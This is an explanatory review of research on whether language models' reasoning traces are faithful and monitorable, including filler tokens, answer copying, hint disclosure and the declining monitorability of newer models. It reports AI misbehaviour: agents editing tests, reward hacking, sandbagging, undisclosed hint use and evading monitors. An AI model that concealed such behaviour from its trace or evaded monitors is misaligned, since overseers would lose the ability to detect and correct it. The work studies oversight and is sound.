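The training experiments showed that a right answer can follow an invalid trace. To test how much an answer depends on its trace, researchers edit the trace for the question the model is answering. That trace is also the text an overseer would read.

### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrase and dots

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four such edits. They mainly tested a chat model with 175 billion weights on eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 traces per question, with an average length of four sentences. Applied to Leah's chocolates, the edits would work like this:

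| Edit | What happens to Leah's trace | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | It stops after 32 + 42 = 74 | Whether the model had settled on its answer before the end |
| Inserted mistake | 74 becomes 64, and the model continues from there | Whether the answer follows the steps |
| Paraphrase | Another model rewords the opening, and the first model continues | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information |
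| Filler | Rows of dots replace the whole trace | Whether extra text helps regardless of what it says |

For truncation and mistakes, they plotted how often the model kept its original answer against the position of the edit, and used the area above the curve as the score, which is 0 if the answer never changed.

| Test | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without a trace (%) | Accuracy with a trace (%) |
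|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The answers depended most on the trace on AQuA, where the model did badly without one, and hardly at all on ARC Easy, where it didn't need one. A trace can also affect answers without being useful. On LogiQA, the trace changed many answers but raised accuracy by only 1 point, so it must have made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected.

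In one AQuA question, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, which makes 7.2 per cent overall. When the inserted mistake changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent. This wasn't among the options, so it picked 4.67 per cent. Here the answer clearly followed the altered text. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model writes the rest of the trace itself and may have corrected the mistake or ignored it, and the score treats both cases the same way.

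Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy, so the wording probably didn't contain hidden information. The dots never improved accuracy and slightly lowered it on two tests.

On seven of the eight tests, a trace changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, traces changed fewer answers as the models got larger or the sums got easier. These results support the claim that the models needed written reasoning less on questions they could already answer. That is weaker than Lanham and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models often produce less faithful reasoning. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from their traces, so one would expect their answers to depend less on them.

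Counting changed answers is also a coarse measure, since a model can become much less sure of an answer without switching to another. *LIFT* (2025) gives a finer version of the truncation test based on probabilities:

score of step *i* = log p(answer | question, full trace) − log p(answer | question, steps before *i*)

Suppose a model gives the answer 39 a probability of 90 per cent after Leah's full trace but 30 per cent if the trace stops before the subtraction. The score is log 3, or about 1.1, even if 39 is the most likely answer both times.

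### What newer models do with filler

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that models can learn to use dots, at least on some problems. The failure of the dots in 2023 had seemed to rule out the idea that a trace helps just by giving the model more computation. They trained a model with 34 million weights from scratch to say whether any three two-digit items in a list add up to 00 when you add each column separately and drop the tens. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because 10 + 73 + 27 gives 00. The model reached perfect accuracy with dots before the answer, but without them its accuracy stayed low on longer lists, even after five times as much training.

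The dots can help because the puzzle splits into parts that don't depend on each other. One dot can hold the sum of 73 and 27, which is 90, while others hold the sums of other pairs. A later layer then looks for a third item that completes one of these sums, here 10. Dots can't replace a calculation in which each step needs the previous result, as in the long iGSM problems. The skill was also hard to learn, because the model needed training examples that spelled out the pair sums in a fixed order. Solutions in which later steps built on earlier ones didn't teach it.

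Some newer models benefit from filler without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer 907 fairly easy competition maths problems without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2 per cent right, and 51.0 per cent when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Dots, nonsense Latin and repeating the problem worked about as well. With written reasoning the model scored 90.6 per cent, so the gain from filler was about 13 per cent of the gain from a reasoning trace. Other models, including GPT-4.1, gained little or nothing from filler.

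Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on nested arithmetic and on multiplying four-digit numbers. The filler was counting from 1 to 100. These are some of their accuracy figures:

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
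| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points in arithmetic, but the researchers couldn't insert the filler into its replies as they did for most models, so that figure may reflect a favourable selection of replies. GPT-5.5 was almost perfect without filler, which left little room for improvement, so testing models at that level would require harder problems.

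*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that filler improved scores on multiple-choice tests by up to 12.4 points, and that smaller models tended to gain more. The 12.4-point gain is the best result from six kinds of filler in varying amounts, so some of it is probably luck.

Filler could also help for reasons other than extra computation, such as changing how the model reads the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found a case of this in Qwen3-235B, which improved at multiplication even when they stopped the filler positions from receiving information about the question. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found direct evidence of computation in two other models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, by examining their internal activity at the filler positions. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent on systems of equations,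 and from 54 to 72 per cent on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?"

When a question required adding two facts, the first fact appeared in the model's activity over the early dots, the second over later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually present but the sum was missing. Brauer and colleagues also copied the activity at the dots from one question into a second question that had the same number to add but a different fact. In 13 per cent of cases, the model then gave the first question's answer. The dots were identical in both questions, so the difference must have been in the hidden activity.

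### The line that states the answer

A written solution usually ends by stating its answer, as in "The answer is 39". Corrupting the end can therefore damage both the last steps of reasoning and a sentence the model could copy. Gabriel Garcia, an independent researcher, tried to separate these effects in *The Last Word Often Wins*. He changed numbers and operators in the first, middle or last third of finished GSM8K solutions, then gave the solutions to models and asked for the answer. He then repeated the test without the answer line. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 6 per cent when given only the question.

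| Part corrupted | With the answer line (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 96 |
| First third | 98 | 94 |
| Middle third | 97 | 90 |
| Last third | 21 | 92 |

Corrupting the last third of the trace lowers the score by 76 points when the answer line is present, but by only 4 points when it is removed. Including the answer line therefore makes the last third look like the only part that matters. Without that line, the middle third becomes slightly more important. The model could presumably work out the last step from the ones before it.

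A second experiment varied the steps and the answer line independently. These are the same model's scores on 300 problems:

| | Right answer line (%) | Wrong answer line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right steps | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong steps | 95 | 2 |

The answer line has the larger effect, but the steps also matter. When the answer line was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy from 2 to 40 per cent. Qwen3-8B gave a similar result. Misra and colleagues had found the same order of harm in training data.

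The top-right cell is what Garcia calls the conflicting-answer test, in which sound reasoning leads to one number and the last line states another. He ran it on several models:

| Model | Correct when the line is right (%) | Correct when the line is wrong (%) | Gave the stated wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97 | 28 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 0 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 2 | 98 |
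| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 99 | 2 | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | 52 | 48 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85 | 39 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96 | 94 | 1 |

Three models with about 7 billion parameters almost always followed the wrong line, and the 32-billion one almost never did. Part of this difference comes from the wording, because the tests of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral used a more forceful wrong ending. When the format was the same for every size, Qwen2.5 followed the wrong line 59 per cent of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6 per cent at 14 billion and 1 per cent at 32 billion. The 100 per cent figure for Qwen2.5-7B also includes answers that differed from the stated wrong answer only by a minus sign, which the model often added for no reason. It gave the exact wrong answer 30 per cent of the time and never gave the right one.

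The position of the wrong answer also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B followed it 59 per cent of the time when it was in the final line, but only 2 per cent of the time when it was in a header before the question. Instruction training doesn't seem to be why the model followed the final line, because a version without that training did so even more often (90 per cent of the time).

Most of these solutions came from the dataset, not from the models themselves. In one test, Qwen2.5-3B read its own correct solutions with a wrong last line added, and it followed that line 69 per cent of the time. When Garcia instead interrupted the model while it was still writing, it gave the right answer 2 per cent of the time after one step, 14 per cent after two, 27 per cent after three and 56 per cent after a complete solution. The steps therefore helped the model reach an answer, even though it tended to copy the answer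 line when it reread the finished text.

### Three controls, and the studies they affect

Garcia proposes three controls for corruption studies. The first is to confirm that the model does much worse with the question alone, since otherwise it may not need the solution at all. The second is to record where the solution states its answer and, if it always does so in the same place, repeat the test without that statement. The third is to corrupt the beginning, middle and end of the solution separately.

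The second control can also cause problems. In some tests, Garcia replaced the answer line with a neutral sentence. One sentence led Qwen2.5-7B to put a minus sign on 94 of 100 answers. With a better one, the model still solved only 27 per cent of problems from intact steps, compared with 61 per cent with the answer line. The clearest evidence at this model size comes from the 76 of 300 problems that it solved both with and without the answer line. On those, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and 11 without it.

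The evidence is also limited to open models with 3 to 32 billion weights and mostly to one kind of corruption. It all comes from one researcher, and many of the comparisons use only 100 problems. The effect shrinks as models get larger, so it may not appear in the much larger models that companies deploy.

Even so, the experiments cast doubt on any claim that late steps matter most if the evidence comes from solutions that end with their answer. They are also relevant to training methods that reward individual steps, since a step may seem important only because it contains the answer.

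The 2023 results are less exposed to this problem. Garcia describes one of his experiments as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' method, but they let the model write the rest of the trace after each mistake, so the final line could change along with the reasoning. Their truncation test is more exposed because, by their own account, traces almost always stated the answer near the end, so cutting the last sentence often removed it. This could explain part of the high score for AQuA, where answers seldom matched the original until the last two sentences. It doesn't easily explain why AQuA scored so much higher than ARC Easy, since traces on both tests would usually have ended with an answer. The paraphrase and filler results don't depend on the answer line.

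### Finding the sentences that change the outcome

Forcing an early answer has another weakness, which is that it gives no credit to a sentence whose effect comes later. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, dealt with this by letting the model finish. They stopped a trace just before a sentence, had the model write a new version from there 100 times, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. They counted only new versions that began with a sentence of clearly different meaning:

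importance = D_KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they diverge.

Calculations seemed to matter most with forced answers, while sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt seemed to matter most with resampling. For example, one problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first thought of 20, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the initial zero doesn't count. Deciding to check the 20 could change the outcome, and the calculations in the check would follow almost automatically from that decision. Forcing an answer halfway through makes the calculations look more important than the decision to check.

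The study covered only 20 traces, one right and one wrong for each of ten hard maths problems, and mainly used one 14-billion-parameter model. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time, where a single sentence is most likely to change the result. They also measured which earlier sentences the model attended to and what happened when they blocked that attention. Both measures agreed weakly with resampling, with average rank correlations of about 0.2.

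Even resampling can underestimate a sentence's importance. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), reasoning models often bring a deleted idea back later in the trace, so removing it once may change nothing. The paper therefore compares only traces in which the idea never appears. *LIFT* points out that a planted mistake may be so unnatural that it disrupts the model for reasons unrelated to its content. Resampling avoids this problem because the model could have written the resampled sentence anyway.

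Tutek and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, edited the model's weights instead of the text of its trace. They erased the information in one step, then checked whether the model's answer changed, which it often did. Suppose one step is that Krishna Shah was Dambar Shah's son. If the model can no longer name the grandson after unlearning this, its answer drew on the knowledge in that step. This method avoids the problem of the answer line because there is no altered sentence to copy, but it relies on erasing one fact without damaging others the answer needs.

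### Answers taken from the question

A model may also skip its trace and answer straight from the question. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding*, measured this by giving Qwen3-8B different traces for the same GSM8K question:

| Trace before the answer | Ordinary answering (%) | Contrastive answering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | |
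| The model's own | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| The dataset's correct solution | 94.9 | 95.8 |
| A solution to another question | 43.4 | 27.8 |

When given a solution to an unrelated question, the model got 43 per cent right, below the 50 per cent it scored with no trace, so the irrelevant solution did some harm. A comparison with the model's normal accuracy alone would hide this, because 43 per cent is nearly half of normal.

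The last column shows a method that makes the model rely more on the trace. It compares each word's probability with and without the trace and favours words that the trace made more likely:

new probability ∝ p(word | question, trace) × [p(word | question, trace) ÷ p(word | question)]

Suppose the only candidates are 39 and 74. The trace raises the probability of 39 from 30 to 60 per cent and lowers that of 74 from 70 to 40. The formula then gives 39 a probability of 84 per cent. With irrelevant solutions, the method lowered accuracy from 43 to 28 per cent, as expected if the model was now relying more on the text it was given.

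Shortcuts were rare when the model used its own reasoning. Of 1,201 traces that human readers judged correct, only 33 led to a wrong answer with ordinary answering, and the new method fixed 10 of those. Another 118 traces were incorrect, of which 8 still led to a right answer, and the new method changed none of these 118 answers. The test with irrelevant solutions therefore shows what the model can do when its trace is useless rather than what it normally does. Yamaguchi cautions that a stronger dependence on the trace doesn't make it a faithful account of the model's reasoning.

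### Explanations passed to a second model

Some systems pass one model's reasoning to another model to check. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied this with 400 questions that require combining several facts. The checking model, a version of DeepSeek, received source passages, a proposed answer and an explanation. It then gave a final answer and a verdict on whether the sources supported it. Only the explanation varied. The table shows how often the outputs differed from those produced with the original explanation, given as a range over three datasets.

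| Explanation | Verdict changed (%) | Final answer changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewording | 1–4 | 0–1 |
| A wrong name, date or other detail | 34–55 | 2–15 |
| An argument for a different answer | 35–51 | 9–30 |

Leaving out the explanation changed accuracy by at most one point. A good explanation added almost nothing because the checker could usually take the answer from the sources or the proposal, but a bad one often changed the verdict. This was partly because the instructions told the checker to look for errors in the explanation. Without that instruction, corrupted explanations changed 10 to 22 per cent of verdicts.

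Many of the changed verdicts were reasonable. Zhang and Wu took explanations with a wrong detail from one dataset and asked the checker about the answer and the explanation separately. It judged that the sources supported the answer in 90 per cent of cases but that the explanation was sound in only 12 per cent. A single yes-or-no verdict had combined these two judgements. But the checker also wrongly accepted 16 of 42 corrupted explanations that the researchers had confirmed as faulty. A person who couldn't see the checker's verdicts rejected or was unsure about 9 of 10 explanations of this kind.

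### Why causal use is not faithfulness

These experiments test whether a text affects an answer, but a text can do that without being faithful. Filler is the clearest example. Dots can raise accuracy, and replacing the hidden activity at the dots can change the answer, so the model is using them, but a reader can't learn anything about the calculation from them. A model that copies the last line of a solution also depends on the text, though not on the reasoning in it.

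An ordinary argument can mislead in the same way. Turpin and colleagues gave models demonstrations in which the right option was always (A). Corrupting a model's argument for (A) might well change its answer, and the trace would then pass the test even though it omits the pattern that led the model to argue for (A).

A faithful trace can also fail the test. Suppose a model internally adds 32 and 42 to get 74, subtracts 35 to get 39, and writes down those steps. If someone changes the 74 in the trace to 64, the model may still answer 39 because it can redo the sum. The edit then has no effect on the answer, even though the original trace described the calculation accurately. Lanham and colleagues make a similar point, that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer isn't necessarily unfaithful.

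Testing faithfulness therefore requires evidence from outside the trace about what caused the answer, such as the pattern that Turpin and colleagues planted. Brauer and colleagues got such evidence from the model's internal activity, using a second language model to help recover 82 to 94 per cent of the intermediate values. Their tasks were simple enough that they knew which values to look for, which is usually not the case with the long traces of a model working on an open-ended problem.

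## What the experiments imply for overseeing models by their traces

The experiments so far suggest an argument against overseeing models by reading their traces. A sceptic could put it in three steps:

1. Models often do about as well after spoiled reasoning, in the prompt or in the training data, as after sound reasoning.
2. So the content of a trace is not what makes it work.
3. So reading that content tells an overseer little about what the model is doing.

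The starting point holds mainly for problems the model could already solve. In base-9 addition, GPT-3.5 lost its entire gain when the examples contained stray sums. Even if the starting point held everywhere, the experiments would not be enough to support the two inferences.

### From spoiled examples to empty traces

The prompting experiments don't support the claim about traces, because Wang and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 mostly wrote valid reasoning even when the rationales in its prompt were invalid. Some results even suggest the opposite, since accuracy fell sharply when the model's own reasoning also got worse, as it did after irrelevant demonstrations.

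The training experiments are much better evidence for the sceptic's view. Models trained on swapped traces solved most of their mazes without ever writing a valid trace, so a useful trace can lack the meaning it appears to have. But those models started from random weights and learned only mazes. Swapped traces mostly didn't help a pretrained model, and they didn't help the small models that learned school maths. The maze result therefore doesn't show how often useful traces lack their apparent meaning in deployed models.

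Deployed models could produce traces that help them reach the answer without justifying it, because developers often reward the answer and ignore the trace. Puduppully and colleagues point to the published training methods for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, in which the reward depends largely on whether the final answer is correct. Their conclusions are narrower than the sceptic's. They note that a model may have reasoned usefully internally even when its written trace is invalid, and that they didn't measure faithfulness.

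### What a monitor looks for

The sceptic assumes that a trace has to be a sound derivation to be worth reading, which is true if the overseer is using it to check the answer. On the hardest school maths problems, nearly a third of the correct answers had invalid traces, and about half of those traces had no visible mistake in format or arithmetic. An overseer who accepted an answer because the working looked tidy would be trusting the working too much.

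Monitors usually have a different job. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, as well as mistakes, among the things they should detect. Suppose an agent has to repair a program so that it passes some tests. In its trace it misdiagnoses the fault, gets a sum wrong and then decides to edit the tests. The reasoning is invalid, but an overseer can see from the trace that the agent decided to edit the tests. If the agent had diagnosed the fault correctly and then edited the tests without mentioning it, the reasoning in the trace would be valid, but the overseer couldn't learn about the edit from it.

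*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI measures monitorability instead of faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its trace is then an incomplete record of the computation, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow it. Monitoring fails if the trace leaves out information the monitor needs, or includes it in a form the monitor can't interpret.

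Traces have often contained explicit signs of misbehavior. Korbak and colleagues cite cases where misbehaving models wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage", and one where an agent explained that it was transferring money because a website had told it to. Such statements are useful whether or not the surrounding argument is valid. But these are cases where monitoring worked, so they don't show how often a model misbehaves without revealing it in the trace.

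### The case against calling it thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to call these texts "intermediate tokens" or "derivational traces" instead of reasoning or thinking traces. They argue that the usual names are wishful, have little evidence behind them, give people false confidence and send research in the wrong direction.

DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and the company used extra data and filtering to reduce this in R1. Kambhampati and colleagues object that "interpretable" here mostly meant resembling English. They also criticise treating a longer trace as a sign of more effort. The maze experiments support this second criticism, since trace length had almost no relation to the difficulty of unfamiliar mazes.

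The best-known example they criticise is the "aha" moment. DeepSeek's researchers were impressed when their model wrote "aha" partway through a problem, as if it had suddenly realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the model has no internal state that could change in this way, and that each step differs from the previous one only in having one more token as input.

The word "aha" on its own is no evidence that the model realised something, but it isn't necessarily meaningless. The model produced it by processing all the text before it, and that processing may have detected an error. The extra token can also affect what follows. When Bogdan and colleagues had a model rewrite its traces from different points, sentences expressing doubt were among those that changed the final answer most. Researchers would have to test whether "aha" reflects a detected error in a particular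 case.

Kambhampati and colleagues' position is also narrower than its slogan. They object only to the idea that users can interpret the tokens, not to research on how the tokens help the model. They exclude an agent's tool calls, which must have a definite meaning because they act on the world outside the model. Their test is whether the prompt and the trace lead logically to the answer. There is good evidence that traces fail this test, at least in the small models whose traces a program can check. That evidence has much less bearing on whether a monitor could spot a plan to edit the tests.

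### Why long reasoning has to be written down

Korbak and colleagues accept that traces are incomplete but defend monitoring them on two grounds: models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to (propensity), and some tasks are too hard for models to do without writing it out (necessity).

The argument from necessity depends on how a transformer works. It processes text through a stack of layers. Information moves up the stack and across to later tokens, but it can't go back down. To run a result through the lower layers again, the model has to write it as a token and read that token as new input. This limits how many steps it can do in a row, where each step needs the result of the one before. For a model with *L* layers that has written *n* tokens, roughly:

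longest chain of dependent operations = *L* × (*n* + 1)

Suppose a model has 80 layers and each step of a calculation takes four of them. It can then do 20 steps in a row before it has to write a token. A 200-step calculation would need at least nine written tokens to carry results forward, and in practice many more, because one token holds so little information.

Dots only give the model more room to compute in parallel. They don't extend its chain of sequential steps, because the same dot appears whatever the model has worked out.

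Korbak and colleagues combine this limit with the observation that models tend to use the words in a trace roughly as people do, because they learn mostly from human text. For hard enough tasks, then, a transformer has to use its trace as working memory, and by default people can understand what it wrote. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, but the trace's readability is only a learned tendency, which further training could weaken.

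One proposal is that traces are more informative when the task is too hard for the model to do without them. But in the maze experiments, the models trained from scratch needed text, but it didn't have to describe the maze. So a model's need for a trace guarantees little about how informative the trace is, unless the model also needs it to contain particular results. Comparing a normal trace with filler tests this better than comparing it with no trace.

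Korbak and colleagues acknowledge another gap in the argument. Even on a hard task, the trace may contain only the innocent part of the reasoning. Repairing a large program might take pages of reasoning, while deciding to edit the tests might take almost none. The argument applies only if the misbehaviour itself needs long reasoning. They think this is likely for many of the most severe risks, such as an AI system copying itself out of a company's control, but leave the question open. As people trust agents with more important work, a harmful action may need no more thought than a harmless one.

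### Hints that models use but don't mention

In April 2025, Anthropic published a direct test of how often models disclose what influenced their answers. Its researchers gave multiple-choice questions to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, with and without a hint about the answer. In one hint, they said that a Stanford professor had indicated an option. In another, they hid the answer in what looked like the question's metadata. In a more worrying kind, they told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, gave it the answer and left it to decide whether to use the answer.

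After confirming that the hints had influenced the answers, the researchers checked whether the traces mentioned them:

| Hints | Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them (%) | DeepSeek R1 mentioned them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All types, on average | 25 | 39 |
| Unauthorised access and similar | 41 | 19 |

The traces that left out the hint weren't just brief. On average, they were substantially longer than the ones that mentioned it.

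The researchers then tried to improve disclosure by training Claude to make better use of its trace on hard maths and coding problems. Disclosure at first rose by a relative 63 per cent on one evaluation and 41 per cent on another, then levelled off. It never rose above 28 per cent on MMLU, the set of exam questions, or 20 per cent on GPQA, the harder set of science questions.

Another experiment rewarded models for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. They learned to do this more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2 per cent of their traces. In an example from Anthropic, a medical question about what increases cancer risk comes with a hint favouring "fish", and the model writes a long case for fish without mentioning the hint.

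How bad these rates are depends on how often a model misbehaves. If each trace had an independent 25 per cent chance of disclosing the behaviour, a monitor that recognised every disclosure would catch at least one of ten instances 94 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent, it would do so only 18 per cent of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a model that hides one use of a hint will probably hide the next. Disclosure at the higher rate could still reveal repeated misbehaviour during testing, but it would be a poor defence against a single serious act.

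Anthropic's researchers point out that their tasks weren't hard enough to require a trace. Copying a hinted answer also takes little computation, so the model doesn't need to write it down. The results therefore show that a model's propensity to write down its reasoning is unreliable, but they don't test cases where it needs to do so. Chen, Crosier Samuel and Weninger, three Harvard students, ran a similar experiment on GPQA and also found large gaps between how often models used a simple wrong hint and how often they admitted it.

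Anthropic found that models disclosed hints less often when the question was harder, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) likewise reports lower monitorability on harder tasks. But a harder question doesn't make a hint any harder to use, and it may give the model more to write about besides the hint. These findings therefore count against the loose claim that difficult tasks produce honest traces, but not against the necessity argument, which is that models have to write down difficult misbehaviour.

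### Scoring what the monitor can tell

The tests that Guan and colleagues released measure how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour. Some add something to the prompt and check whether the monitor can detect its effect. In others, the monitor has to identify how the model solved a problem or a property of the result. OpenAI has published scores for several of its models, from o1 to GPT-5.4, in the reports that accompany them.

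The score, g-mean², is designed to penalise a monitor that flags everything:

g-mean² = share of real cases caught × share of harmless cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the real cases and clears 90 per cent of the harmless ones scores 0.72. One that flags every case scores 0 because it clears none of the harmless ones, even though it catches all the real ones.

When the test adds a hint, the researchers can't tell which individual answers it caused. They can only compare how often the model gives the hinted answer with and without it:

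total effect = rate with the hint − rate without it

If the model chooses a wrong option 60 per cent of the time with the hint and 20 per cent without it, the hint's total effect is 40 percentage points, so the hint accounts for only 40 of every 60 wrong choices, or two thirds. It wouldn't make sense to penalise the monitor for not attributing the other third to the hint.

This creates a problem when the hint has little or no effect. Guan and colleagues sampled each version of a question 30 times and originally kept every question where the estimated effect was above zero. But if a hint has no effect, chance will put the estimate above zero about half the time. The monitor is then penalized for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist.

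They solve this by using some of the samples to choose the questions and the rest to score the monitor. They estimate each question's effect from 18 of the 30 samples from each version, and keep the question only if the estimate is more than 1.96 times its standard error. If the model gives the hinted answer 3 times out of 18 without the hint, 8 times with it wouldn't be enough, but 9 would. The remaining 12 samples from each version then provide a fresh estimate. Using the same samples for both would favour questions whose effects looked large by chance.

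The correction changed the results of a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. During one reinforcement learning run, the model almost stopped sandbagging, and many of its wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. This made the monitor's score seem to fall, as if the model were learning to hide what it was doing. Under the new rule, too few questions qualified to report a score after about 600 training steps.

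A disclosure rate is therefore unreliable when the hint had little effect, much like a share of gain retained when the gain was small.

### Models that need the trace less and control it more

An overseer can rely on the necessity argument only while models can't do hard tasks without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute has been testing this on new models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

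The institute measured reasoning without a trace by giving models maths problems and not letting them write any working. It rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. According to Ifeng's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. Part of the improvement could come from memorisation if some of the problems were in Astra's training data, a possibility the institute had raised when it tested the model before release.

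Researchers also measure how well a model can control its own trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuring results in March 2026. The researchers built more than 13,000 tasks from standard tests and gave each one an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. Thirteen reasoning models followed the instruction between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. The models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to break it.

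Larger models had somewhat more control, but models had less control the longer they reasoned. Reinforcement learning on maths also cut one small model's score to less than a tenth of its earlier value. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

By the autumn, the picture had changed:

| Measure | Earlier models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problems solved without a trace | About 6 minutes of a student's time | About 40 minutes |
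| Traces of 750–1,250 tokens that followed the instruction | 1.7% (GPT-5.5 Thinking), 16.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 60.9% |

The control figures are OpenAI's own. They compare traces of similar length, which matters because short traces are easier to control. The company's safety report on Astra, as quoted by Gizmodo, found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Ifeng reports that Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors.

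Writing in lowercase when instructed is very different from concealing a plan, although recent tests suggest that the newest models are also somewhat better at evading monitors. In a UK AISI test, models had to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. All the models were following explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models do this unprompted.

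Pachocki and colleagues looked for causes in how OpenAI trains its models. Better text prediction and some changes to the architecture improve models' ability to reason without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase their control over the trace. The researchers describe these two abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect the combination to make more intelligent models harder to monitor.

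Their finding about reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the March finding that it reduced control. The March result came from one small model trained on maths, so the kind of training may matter. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* supports this. It examines reports that monitorability rises early in reinforcement learning and finds that the improvement depends heavily on the data, and that varied problems and practice in following instructions are both critical. Training with longer traces sometimes reduced the improvement even as accuracy rose.

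The same study found that in more monitorable models, the trace and answer tokens both attended more to the prompt, while the answer tokens often attended less to the trace. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but the result casts some doubt on the assumption that a trace becomes more informative as the answer depends on it more.

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. By December, Taylor and colleagues reported that some of the properties they track were weakening faster than they had expected. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

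The jump from 6 to 40 minutes shrinks the set of tasks for which a model has to write things down. An overseer would still have to test directly how much a model could plan without a trace, since nobody knows how to convert minutes of competition maths into the difficulty of, say, sabotaging software.

### Training traces to be more informative

If monitorability won't last by itself, developers could try to train for it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* starts from the mutual information between a trace and the model's output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

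I(trace; output) = H(output) − H(output | trace)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose a coding model cheats on half of its tasks, and we care only about whether it cheated. Before we read the trace, our uncertainty is 1 bit. If the trace always shows whether the model cheated, the remaining uncertainty is 0, so the trace provides 1 bit of information. A trace that is the same row of dots every time provides 0 bits.

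The paper shows that some mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. A trace could reveal cheating through a pattern that no monitor recognises, such as an odd choice of variable names. The paper calls this kind of shortfall an information gap. Monitoring can also suffer from elicitation error, when the monitor doesn't make the best possible judgement from the information it has, perhaps because its instructions are poor.

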